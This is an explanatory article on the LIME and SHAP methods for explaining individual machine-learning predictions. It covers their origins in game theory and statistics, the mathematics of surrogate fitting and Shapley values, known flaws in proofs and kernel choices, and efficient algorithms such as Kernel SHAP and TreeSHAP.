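# LIME and SHAP: how two explanation methods from the University of Washington spread, and what their explanations are worth

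## Where LIME and SHAP came from

LIME and SHAP are two methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) appeared in 2016 and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017, both from the University of Washington. Given a model and one input, each method assigns a number to each part of the input, showing how much that part raised or lowered the prediction. In their general form, both methods only need to feed the model inputs and record its outputs, without access to its internals.

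People want such methods for models whose rules nobody can read, such as a forest of a thousand decision trees or a large neural network. Either may predict better than a formula with five weights, which a person can understand just by reading it.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses such a model to estimate each loan applicant's chance of repaying. The average estimate is 70%. One applicant gets 55%, and the bank turns her down. She wants to know why, and a loan officer has to decide whether to stand by the refusal.

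The model's inputs, such as her income, her debts and her years in her current job, are its features. In a text, the features may be words, and in a photograph they may be patches of the image. After the model has given its estimate, a separate method might calculate that her income raised the figure by 4 points, her debts lowered it by 12 and her short time in the job lowered it by 7, which together explain why her estimate is 15 points below the average. Each of these numbers is an attribution. Together they form a post hoc explanation, so called because it is produced after the estimate and from outside the model.

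The method calculates the numbers by running the model on perturbed inputs, which are altered copies of her application. One copy might replace her debts with a typical applicant's. If the estimate changes sharply, her debts mattered. The quality of the explanation depends first on its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the model does. If the model reacts to her postcode but the explanation lists her debts, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. A faithful explanation may still reveal that the model had a terrible reason, and people often ask for explanations to find such reasons.

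*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, separates two decisions that an explanation might inform: whether to act on one prediction, and whether to use a model at all. Developers usually base the second decision on accuracy on test data, and the paper gives an example of how this can mislead them. A classifier sorted messages from old internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* points out that the test messages had the same quirk, so the test could not expose the problem. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell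 to 57.3%, not much better than chance.

### Sharing out a payoff

The mathematics behind SHAP is much older than research on explaining machine learning models. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for cooperative games, in which players earn something together and must divide it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's share as his "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". This is the average of what the player adds on joining, taken over every possible order in which the players could join. By the time Hart (2008) wrote *Shapley Value*, the rule had become a central concept of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics.

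In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave volunteers a puzzle that shows how the rule works. Three men take a quiz and together win $1 for each question the top scorer gets right. The first man gets five right, the second four and the third none, so they win $5. If the first man joins before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. In the opposite order, the second adds $4 and the first adds $1. Averaging over the two orders gives the first man $3 and the second $2. The third gets nothing because he never adds anything.

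Statisticians independently arrived at the same averaging several times while working on regression with correlated predictors. If income and education rise together, the credit each receives for predicting health depends on which one enters the calculation first. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging over all orders of entry, according to Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007). Chevan and Sutherland published a more general version in 1991 without recognising Shapley's rule in it, and Stufken noticed the identity a year later. According to Pintér's *Regression games*, Lipovetsky and Conklin knew of neither paper when they applied the Shapley value by name in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (2001). Pintér takes the repeated discovery as a sign that the idea is a natural one. Grömping was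 more critical, writing that many fields "appear to have reinvented the wheel".

All of these authors divided up a regression's fit to a whole data set, but the refused applicant needs her own prediction divided up. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010), from the University of Ljubljana, showed how to do this for any type of classifier. Earlier general methods altered one feature at a time, and the paper used the logical expression "1 OR 1" to show why that fails. Hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so both values seem irrelevant and nothing is left to explain the result.

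They addressed this by considering every subset of features. When both values are hidden, the chance that the result is 1 is three quarters, since three of the four possible combinations give 1. Knowing either value, or both, raises that chance to 1. Shapley's rule splits this gain of one quarter equally, so each value gets one eighth.

Exact calculation takes too long when there are many features, because each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore sampled orderings of the features at random. They calculated that about 65,000 samples per feature would bring 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true values, even in the worst case. On most of their data sets, an explanation took less than a minute on a laptop, but for one model of heart-rhythm data with 279 features it took more than an hour. They also tried the method on breast-cancer records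 and reported that oncologists found such explanations very useful, but gave no measurements to support this.

A third group, at Carnegie Mellon University, came to the Shapley value from concern about discrimination. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) describes reports that could explain to a person why a lender refused her, or show a regulator whether a system treats groups differently. Datta and colleagues imagined a removal firm whose hiring software receives both an applicant's gender and her ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated, so a statistical association cannot reveal which one the software uses. If replacing each woman's recorded gender with a random value leaves the number of women hired unchanged, gender had no influence of its own. Because some inputs matter only in combination, they averaged an input's influence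 over many sets of inputs, and the Shapley value was one of the averages they used.

### Two papers from Seattle

In August 2016, doctoral student Marco Tulio Ribeiro and his advisers, Carlos Guestrin and Sameer Singh, presented LIME at KDD, a data-mining conference. LIME records a model's outputs on altered copies of one input, then fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to those outputs. The surrogate approximates the original model only near that input. LIME does not use game theory. The LIME paper briefly mentions the 2010 Ljubljana paper as earlier work that also altered inputs but had a narrower aim.

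LIME stood out because it was designed for the person reading the explanation. A list of a thousand weights is hard to make sense of, so LIME keeps only a few features and expresses them in terms a person can recognise, such as words, even when the model itself works with long strings of numbers. The paper's opening illustration is a model that predicts flu. The doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" counted for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" against it, and can compare this with what she knows of the patient.

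The LIME paper's acknowledgements include Scott Lundberg, then a doctoral student of Su-In Lee at the same university. In *Explainable AI for Science and Medicine*, a talk at Microsoft, Lundberg said that medical problems led him to the subject, including how to support doctors' decisions during anaesthesia. In November 2016, Lundberg and Lee released a short forerunner of SHAP, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. They extended the Ljubljana method and argued that LIME's own examples were approximations to Shapley values, with a different rule for weighting the perturbed inputs.

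Lundberg and Lee published the full version, the SHAP paper, in 2017. They presented LIME as one of six existing methods that explain a prediction by adding one number per feature to a starting value, as in the loan example. Three of the others were the Shapley-based methods of Lipovetsky and Conklin, Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and Datta's group. The remaining two, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit backwards through the layers of a neural network. Lundberg and Lee then proved that only Shapley's way of choosing the numbers satisfies three conditions they thought any explanation should meet. LIME was flawed by this standard because its creators had chosen its weighting by rule of thumb.

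Lundberg and Lee were not the first to use Shapley values to explain single predictions. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, credits that idea to the 2010 Ljubljana paper. Lundberg and Lee named their predecessors and thanked Ribeiro, Štrumbelj and Zick for feedback. Their new contributions were the common framework and a way to obtain Shapley values from a LIME-style regression, which needed fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling did. They report in a footnote that, while preparing the manuscript, they discovered an equivalent formulation of the regression from econometrics, published in 1988.

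### What the reviewers thought

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* presented SHAP in 2017 at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The conference publishes the reviews of papers it accepts. The reviewers praised the paper's theory, but one criticized its details quite harshly.

The first reviewer recommended acceptance, praising a "novel and sound theoretical framework" in a field where most methods were ad hoc, but said that one of the paper's algorithms was wrong. Max SHAP was supposed to divide credit when a model outputs the largest of its inputs. The reviewer took two inputs of 10 and 6, with reference values (the values that stand in for an absent input) of 9 and 0. The second input never affects the output, which rises from 9 to 10 because of the first, but the algorithm gave the second input a score of 3. The reviewer also found the proof behind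 the regression method incomplete and hastily written. The supporting computer code compared results for one particular model, when it should have compared the general coefficients.

The reviewer also objected to the claim that SHAP gives better explanations than its rivals, calling it "contentious". The paper supported this claim with two puzzles, the quiz winnings, given to 52 online volunteers, and a sickness score based on fever and cough, given to 30. In both, the most common answers agreed with SHAP more closely than with other methods. The reviewer thought the paper had picked cases that favoured SHAP, and described one that might not, a unit in an image-recognition network that outputs zero unless it finds a certain pattern. When the unit is shown random noise, it outputs zero, and a person would probably say that no pixel mattered. SHAP could still give positive scores to pixels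 that happen to resemble the pattern and negative scores to the rest.

The reviewer later added that the authors had addressed these concerns. The published paper does include LIME in a comparison on handwritten digits, where the reviewer had complained it was missing. Corrections could fix the algorithm and the proof, but they could hardly settle whether SHAP matches human intuition in general, because two puzzles are very little evidence.

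The second reviewer called the use of the Shapley value "very novel", although the paper itself lists three predecessors. This reviewer also asked why SHAP does not simply return a model's own weights when the model is already a readable sum of yes-or-no features. (The numbers differ because SHAP measures each feature against its average.) The third reviewer found the work technically sound and wanted more on the trade-off between accuracy and computing time. None of the three asked whether the scores would help a loan officer or a doctor make better decisions.

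### After Washington

Both lead authors moved to Microsoft Research. Microsoft's video series *The Science Behind InterpretML* introduces Ribeiro there as the creator of LIME and Lundberg as the creator of SHAP. In 2022 the two published work as equal first authors on testing and debugging language models, a different approach from scoring the inputs to one prediction, as LIME and SHAP do. Ribeiro has also worked at Google DeepMind. By 2025 both were at Microsoft AI, and *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical diagnosis by language models, lists them among its six lead authors.

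### Kinds of evidence

Research on LIME and SHAP now ranges from theorems to statutes, and different kinds of evidence are useful for different questions. A proof applies to every model that meets its assumptions, so it can establish that a score must have some property, or that the score can never be used to answer some question. But a bank cannot use the proof to determine whether its own model meets those assumptions.

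To test whether explanations are faithful to a model, someone has to run the methods on real models and measure the results. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any one input, and found that LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to models people can already read, but weaker evidence that it is faithful to the opaque models it is meant to explain.

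Only experiments with people can test directly whether explanations improve decisions, and results from students or paid online workers may not apply to loan officers. A medical case report can show that attributions once exposed a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not outside it. It can't show how often attributions do this, because nobody knows how many shortcuts went unnoticed. Surveys of companies record what practitioners say they use and why, and legal documents set out a lender's obligations to applicants it refuses, but neither wide use nor legal acceptance is evidence that the scores are faithful to the model.

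## How LIME explains a prediction

LIME's surrogate model is a short linear formula that imitates the original model near one input. The formula's weights are the attributions.

### From an input to a list of scores

LIME first divides the input into parts that can be present or absent. These are the distinct words in a text, or patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours in a photograph. O'Reilly's introduction to LIME shows a picture of a tree frog with the absent patches replaced by plain grey. For a review, LIME only has to delete words and pass the rest to the model, regardless of how the model processes the text internally.

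LIME next makes perturbed copies of the input. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how this works for text. For each copy, the software picks a random number of words to delete, chooses that many at random and deletes every occurrence of each. It uses 5,000 copies by default, and the model scores them all. LIME then weights each copy by its closeness to the original, so a review missing one word counts for more than a review with only two words left.

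To keep the surrogate short, LIME uses only K parts, a number the user chooses. It selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so sets many to exactly zero. As Christoph Molnar explains in the textbook chapter *LIME*, the penalty starts strong enough to exclude every part, then weakens until K parts have entered the formula. LIME then refits the weights of those K parts without the Lasso penalty.

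Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the input, f is the model and ξ(x) is the explanation. G is the set of possible surrogates, in this case all linear formulas, and g is one of them. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For texts and images, Ω is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite if it uses more. The error L is a weighted sum over all the perturbed inputs:

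L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is a perturbed input in the form the model needs, and z′ is the same input written as a row of ones and zeros for the parts present and absent. The surrogate's output g(z′) is a constant, the intercept, plus the weights of the parts present. The bracket is therefore the gap between model and surrogate on one copy, and πₓ(z) is that copy's weight:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

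This function is the kernel, where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. An exact copy has weight 1, and the weight falls towards zero as the distance grows. With a small σ it falls quickly, so only close copies affect the fit.

The released software differs from the paper in how it selects parts and how it fits their weights. According to the LIME package's documentation, the software adds parts one at a time if K is six or less; otherwise, it fits a model to all the parts and keeps those with the largest weights. Lasso is optional. The final fit is a ridge regression, which mildly penalizes large weights, whereas the paper's final fit has no penalty.

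LIME's computing time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model, not on the size of the data set. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for an image-recognition network.

### A two-word review

Suppose a model scores how positive a review is, from 0 to 1, and the review is "not bad". Keeping or deleting each word gives only four versions, so LIME can use each once. If D² is the number of deleted words and σ is about 1.2, the kernel gives the weights below.

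| Text | Model's score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The best-fitting surrogate has an intercept of 0.1, a weight of 0.4 for "not" and a weight of 0.2 for "bad". Its score for the full review is 0.7, compared with the model's 0.8. No linear formula could match all four of the model's scores, because it has no term for the two words appearing together. Each word alone lowers the score from the 0.5 of an empty text, but the two together raise it to 0.8.

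Both attributions are positive, which is correct in that deleting either word from "not bad" lowers the score. A reader might still conclude that the model scores "bad" as praise, although "bad" alone scores 0.1.

If all four texts count equally, the attributions become 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad". With a narrower kernel that weights the texts 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, they become 0.62 and 0.42. The model and the review have not changed, but "bad" has gone from a fifth as important as "not" to two thirds as important. The explanation therefore depends on the kernel, which the reader usually doesn't see.

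### Explaining a row of a table

LIME can remove a word from a text, but a loan application must have a value for income, so "absent" needs another meaning in tables. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure. LIME divides each column into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. If the refused applicant's income lies in the second bin, the feature becomes something like "income between 28,000 and 41,000". A perturbed copy has this feature if its income lies in the same bin; otherwise the feature is absent.

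To make a copy, LIME picks a bin at random in every column and draws a value from within it, so the copies are spread across the whole range of the data, not gathered around the applicant. Each copy's weight depends on how many of its values fall in a different bin from the applicant's. LIME also draws each column separately, so it can produce a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The model's training data may include no one like that, but LIME still uses the model's output for that copy in the fit.

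Binning also means that two applicants who share a bin in every column get the same explanation, apart from random variation between runs, even if the model gives them quite different estimates. If a bin boundary falls between two almost equal incomes, the applicants who earn them can get different explanations.

### What the kernel width does

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) gave the first mathematical analysis of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*. They worked out the values LIME's scores approach as the number of copies grows, starting with linear models and a simplified version of LIME for tables that measures closeness by actual distance instead of by counting bins. The results were partly reassuring, since each score was proportional to the model's weight for that column, and columns the model ignored scored zero.

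However, the factor of proportionality depended on the kernel width and varied between columns. In the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, the two columns matter equally, but a kernel width of 1 gave them scores of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second column dropped out of the explanation.

They later proved that in the default table version, the width makes no difference to the scores of a linear model. The number of bins does affect them, because each score is the model's weight for the column multiplied by the difference between the average value in the applicant's bin and the average across the other bins. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the applicant's value is 1. With four bins, the difference is about 3.3. With five, she is in the middle bin, which averages 0, and the other bins together also average 0, so her score is zero however heavily the model relies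 on that column.

For nonlinear models, the width matters in the default version too. Garreau and von Luxburg trained such a model on wine data and found that one feature's score changed sign as they varied the width. With very narrow kernels, every score fell to zero because the few copies that kept any weight had less influence on the fit than the ridge penalty. Mardaoui and Garreau saw a similar reversal in a text, where the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in its favour above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they knew of no principled way to choose the width.

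For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel to avoid the range of widths where scores vanish or change sign, and they consider the default satisfactory. But widening the kernel makes LIME less local. At the extreme, all copies count equally, and a column's score reflects how the model's average output in the applicant's bin compares with its average output overall, which describes applicants in general better than it describes the woman who was refused.

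The default width is not far from this extreme. For data with d columns, Garreau and von Luxburg give it as √(0.75d), while Molnar, citing the code, gives it as 0.75√d. A copy that differs from the applicant in every column still has a weight of 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the formula, compared with 1 for a perfect match. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also argues that the default is too wide to be truly local. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a narrow kernel for strongly curved models, but warns that LIME wastes many samples on copies too distant to matter.

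Some variants choose the kernel width automatically. One of them, OptiLIME, balances the surrogate's accuracy against the stability of its scores, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025). But stable scores can still be wrong, and there is no correct answer to tune the width against, because, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out, nobody knows the true local importance of features in a real application. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind depends on such choices, and they propose a checklist for reporting them. For LIME, that would mean publishing the kernel width and the sampling method along with the scores.

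### Tests on models people can read

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on two kinds of simple classifier, logistic regressions and decision trees, which judged reviews of books and DVDs using at most ten words of each. They had LIME name ten words and measured its recall, the share of the words the classifier actually used that appeared on LIME's list. Recall was above 90% for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. A rival procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where deleting a single word often leaves the prediction unchanged.

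A method that failed this test would deserve no trust on harder models, but passing it is a modest achievement. If a tree used four words, LIME could list those four and six irrelevant ones and still have perfect recall. Recall ignores the size and sign of the scores, which the kernel can change. The researchers had also tuned LIME's settings for the experiment. Most importantly, a classifier limited to ten words has little room for combinations like "not bad". A large neural network may respond to hundreds of words in combination, and nobody has a list of the right ones to compare with LIME's.

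Later proofs support the same conclusion. Mardaoui and Garreau studied a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gives high scores to those three words and scores near zero to the rest. The formal guarantee requires a number of copies that grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, far more than the default 5,000, but in their experiments 5,000 copies were enough to match the theory well. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), by Garreau and Mardaoui, reports that LIME gives sensible explanations of simple shape detectors and linear models. For smooth models, LIME's scores resemble those of integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the real one.

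Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, greying out patches cannot reveal the reason, since the tone belongs to the whole picture. If the model curves sharply even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbed copies and showing the result to the user. The software calculates this fit as R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For "not bad" with the weights in the table, R² is only 0.53. A low R² is a useful warning, but a high one shows only that the surrogate fits the copies LIME happened to make, including any that describe impossible applicants.

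### Choosing which predictions to inspect

Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to see more than one explanation, but won't read thousands. SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick") chooses a small set of cases to show them. It first runs LIME on every available case and records the absolute value of each feature's score. A feature's overall importance is the square root of the sum of these values across all cases, so a word that helps explain many documents ranks high. SP-LIME then picks cases one at a time, each time taking the case whose not-yet-covered features have the highest total importance.

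In the paper's toy example of five documents and five words, the method picks the second and fifth documents, which together cover four of the words. The third would add nothing because the second already covers its words. Picking greedily does not always find the best set, but it guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The method suits texts better than images because patches in different photographs don't correspond to each other the way repeated words do. The paper does not settle how to apply the method to images.

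Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with simulated users. They added ten artificial features that helped predict the answer in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was almost equal but whose test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. The simulated user looked at a few explanations, distrusted every artificial feature in them, and chose the forest that relied less on those features. The user chose the forest with higher test accuracy more often when SP-LIME selected the cases to explain than when they were selected at random, especially when the user saw only a few explanations.

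This shows that SP-LIME can reveal a classifier's shortcut, provided the user recognises it. The simulated user always did, but a person has to work it out, as students had to in another of the paper's experiments, where a classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them.

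## How SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs

SHAP treats the features of one input as players in a game and the model's output as their joint payoff, then divides the payoff among them by Shapley's rule. For every possible set of features, the rule needs the output the model would give if only those features were known. The value function supplies these numbers. For the review "not bad", deleting the words outside each set gives four values: 0.8 with both words, 0.3 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "bad" alone and 0.5 with neither.

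A loan application can't leave income blank, so for tables SHAP fills absent features from background data, usually a sample of training rows. To find the value of knowing only the applicant's income and debts, the software keeps those two entries, copies the others from each background row in turn, and averages the model's outputs. If it keeps none of her entries, the result is the average estimate, which is 70% in the loan example. Other ways of removing a feature can give different scores.

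### From orders of joining to a formula

SHAP can add the two words of "not bad" to the model's input in two orders. In each order, a word's contribution is the change in the model's score when SHAP adds that word.

| Order of joining | "not" adds | "bad" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.05 |

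The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.3, the difference between the full review's 0.8 and the empty text's 0.5.

Ten features can join in more than 3.6 million orders, but many of these repeat the same comparison. What a feature adds depends on which features are already there, not on the order in which they arrived. The formula therefore groups the orders by set:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

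Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, M is the number of features and v is the value function. The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is defined as 1. The second bracket is the change in v when feature i is added to S.

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Sarpong and Commey explain that the members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways before i, and the remaining features in (M − |S| − 1)! ways after it. For "not", S is either empty or contains "bad", and each case accounts for half the orders, so the formula gives ½ × (−0.2) + ½ × 0.7 = 0.25. With three features, the empty set and the pair each get a weight of one third, and the two single-feature sets get one sixth each.

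The same scores can also be calculated from the words' separate and joint effects. On its own, "not" changes the model's score by −0.2 and "bad" changes it by −0.4. If those were the only effects, the full review would score −0.1. It scores 0.8, so the two words have a joint effect of 0.9. Shapley's rule splits this equally, which gives "not" −0.2 + 0.45 = 0.25 and "bad" −0.4 + 0.45 = 0.05. The model reacts strongly to "bad", which lowers the score by 0.4 on its own and raises it by 0.5 when "not" is present, but a reader who sees only the 0.05 might think that the model hardly reacts to the word.

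### Three conditions, and a fourth

Lundberg and Lee asked for three properties in an additive explanation, the kind that adds one number per feature to a starting value.

Local accuracy means that the starting value and the attributions must add up to the model's output for the input. For the review, 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.8. LIME doesn't guarantee this, and with the kernel used earlier its surrogate gave the review 0.7.

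Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. For example, the word "excellent" gets no credit for a review that doesn't contain it. All six methods that Lundberg and Lee compared already met this condition.

Consistency is a more demanding condition. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, the feature's score must not fall. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses two small decision trees that score a patient's risk of disease to show how an older method breaks this condition. Tree A outputs 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. Tree B is the same except that it adds 10 for anyone with a cough. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average output is 20 for tree A and 25 for tree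 B.

Ando Saabas's older method follows a patient down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the symptom tested at that point. Tree A tests for fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, the average goes from 20 to 40 and then to 80, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. Tree B tests for cough first, and the average goes from 25 to 50 and then to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough matters more in tree B, but its score drops from 40 to 25. Shapley's rule gives each symptom 30 in tree A, and it gives cough 35 and fever 30 in tree B.

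Lundberg and Lee's theorem states that, for a given value function, Shapley values are the only additive explanation with all three properties. They based it on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, who also required symmetry, meaning that two features that add the same amount to every set must get the same score. Lundberg and Lee dropped this requirement, arguing that consistency already implies it.

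That argument is wrong. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample. Suppose a method always credits features in the same order. If "not" always comes before "bad", the review's scores are −0.2 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad". They add up correctly, and absent words get nothing. The method is also consistent, because a word that comes to add more to every set also adds more in that order. The method therefore meets all three conditions, but its scores are not the Shapley values.

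Van Batenburg proved the theorem after restoring symmetry and limiting the conditions to features present in the input. The case for SHAP therefore rests on four conditions, not three. The added condition doesn't count against using Shapley values, since few people would want a score to depend on the order of the columns in a spreadsheet. Van Batenburg also points out in the thesis that the 2017 paper prints the Shapley formula with the wrong weights, so that in one example the scores add up to 1 when the model's output is 2. The 2018 paper on trees prints the correct formula.

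The theorem also applies only after someone has chosen a value function. Sarpong and Commey use the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the reference value for each input is 0, each gets half the credit. If the first input's reference value is 1 and the second's is 0, the second input gets all the credit. Each answer is the only correct one for its value function, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing between them. Chen, Covert and colleagues make the same point in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), writing that machine-learning models "are not coalitional games by default".

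### Turning LIME's regression into Shapley values

LIME's surrogate is also an additive explanation, with the intercept as its starting value. It must therefore either return Shapley values or break one of the conditions. With its usual settings it breaks them, but Lundberg and Lee found settings that work. They kept LIME's squared error, removed the complexity penalty Ω and replaced the kernel with this one:

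π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

Here k is the number of features present in the perturbed input z′, and C(M, k) is the number of different sets of k features. Kernel SHAP fits the regression with these weights, and it returns the Shapley values when fitted to every possible set of features.

When no features are present, k is 0, and when all of them are, M − k is 0. In both cases the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. Any gap between the surrogate and the model on either of those inputs would make the total error infinite, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. Its intercept must therefore equal the model's output for the empty set, and the intercept plus all the scores must equal the output for the full input, as local accuracy requires.

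For "not bad", the intercept must be 0.5 and the two scores must add up to 0.3. If "not" scores a, then "bad" scores 0.3 − a, and only a remains to be found. The texts "not" and "bad" each have a weight of ½, so the error to minimise is:

½ × (0.5 + a − 0.3)² + ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 − a − 0.1)² = ½ × (a + 0.2)² + ½ × (0.7 − a)²

The first term is smallest when a is −0.2, and the second when a is 0.7. These two values are the contributions that "not" made in the two orders of joining. The total squared error is smallest at their mean, 0.25, which leaves 0.05 for "bad". The algebra is much longer with more features. Lundberg and Lee's proof is incomplete, according to van Batenburg, whose thesis gives a full one.

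Forcing the fitted surrogate to match the model exactly on the full review makes it less accurate on other inputs. It gives "not" alone a score of 0.75, while the model gives it 0.3, and it gives "bad" alone 0.55, while the model gives it 0.1. Local accuracy guarantees that the scores have the right total, but not that the surrogate imitates the model on any other input.

Kernel SHAP is also less local than LIME. With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives an input that keeps one feature the same weight as an input that keeps nine, and 70 times the weight of an input that keeps five. LIME would give the input with one feature much less weight than the input with nine. SHAP explains why the refused applicant's estimate differs from the average, whereas LIME is at least meant to describe how the model treats applicants similar to her.

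Software can't compute with infinite weights. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) replaces them with the two equations those weights imply. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for R and Python, suggests using a very large weight instead, such as one million.

### The cost of an exact answer

Each feature can be present or absent, so M features form 2^M sets, and the exact calculation needs the value of every set. Ten features form 1,024 sets, 20 form about a million, and 30 about a billion. With 100 rows of background data, every set except the full one takes 100 runs of the model, so explaining one applicant with 20 features would take about 100 million runs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, well below the number of words in many documents or in a long prompt to a language model. Chen and colleagues note that computing Shapley values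 is NP-hard in general, so a fast exact method that works for every model is unlikely.

Sampling makes the calculation feasible by using only some of the sets. One approach is to draw random orders in which the features join. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did this separately for each feature. ApproShapley instead adds all the features one after another in each sampled order. This halves the number of model runs, because the output after one feature joins is also the output before the next one does. It also makes the scores add up exactly.

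Kernel SHAP samples sets of inputs instead of orders, with probabilities proportional to the kernel. It always includes the empty and full sets, and fits the regression to the sample. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, Kernel SHAP gave more accurate estimates than the older sampling method for the same number of model runs. LIME's scores on the same trees could differ substantially from the Shapley values.

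The original method came with no guidance on how many samples to take. Covert and Lee compared it with a version they could prove was unbiased, meaning correct on average. In 250 repeated explanations of one prediction from census data, the original had almost no bias and varied much less from run to run, so they recommended keeping it. They suspected that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and *Shapley Values* (2025) confirmed this mathematically. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many samples.

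Covert and Lee also proposed an improvement that takes little computation. Whenever the software samples a set of features, it should also run the model on the set of all the other features. Chen and colleagues tested this paired version on boosted-tree models, whose exact scores they could calculate. It approached those scores fastest on data with 10 and 79 features. On a data set with 280 features, methods that took more samples for the features whose contributions varied most did better.

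### Exact scores for trees

Sampling is unnecessary for models built from decision trees. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues presented TreeSHAP, an algorithm that uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact scores.

They began with a slow method for finding the value of one set of features. The software starts at the top of a tree. If the tree tests a feature in the set, it follows the branch that matches the input. If the tree tests an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. In tree A, with only the fever known, the software follows the "fever" branch and then both cough branches, whose outputs are 80 and 0. If half the feverish patients in the training data had a cough, the value is 40.

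Repeating this for every set takes time proportional to T × L × 2^M, where T is the number of trees and L is the largest number of leaves, or end points, in any tree. TreeSHAP avoids the repetition by sending all the sets down the tree together. At each branch, it records the proportion of sets of each size that would pass through. It keeps the sizes separate because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on them. At each leaf, it uses these proportions to credit the leaf's output to the features tested on the way there. A feature's score for the whole forest is the sum of its scores for the individual trees.

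This takes O(TLD²) time, so the time grows in proportion to the number of trees T, the number of leaves L and the square of the depth D, the largest number of tests on any path. For trees of depth 10 and an input with M = 100 features, D² is 100, while 2^M has 31 digits. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction by 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

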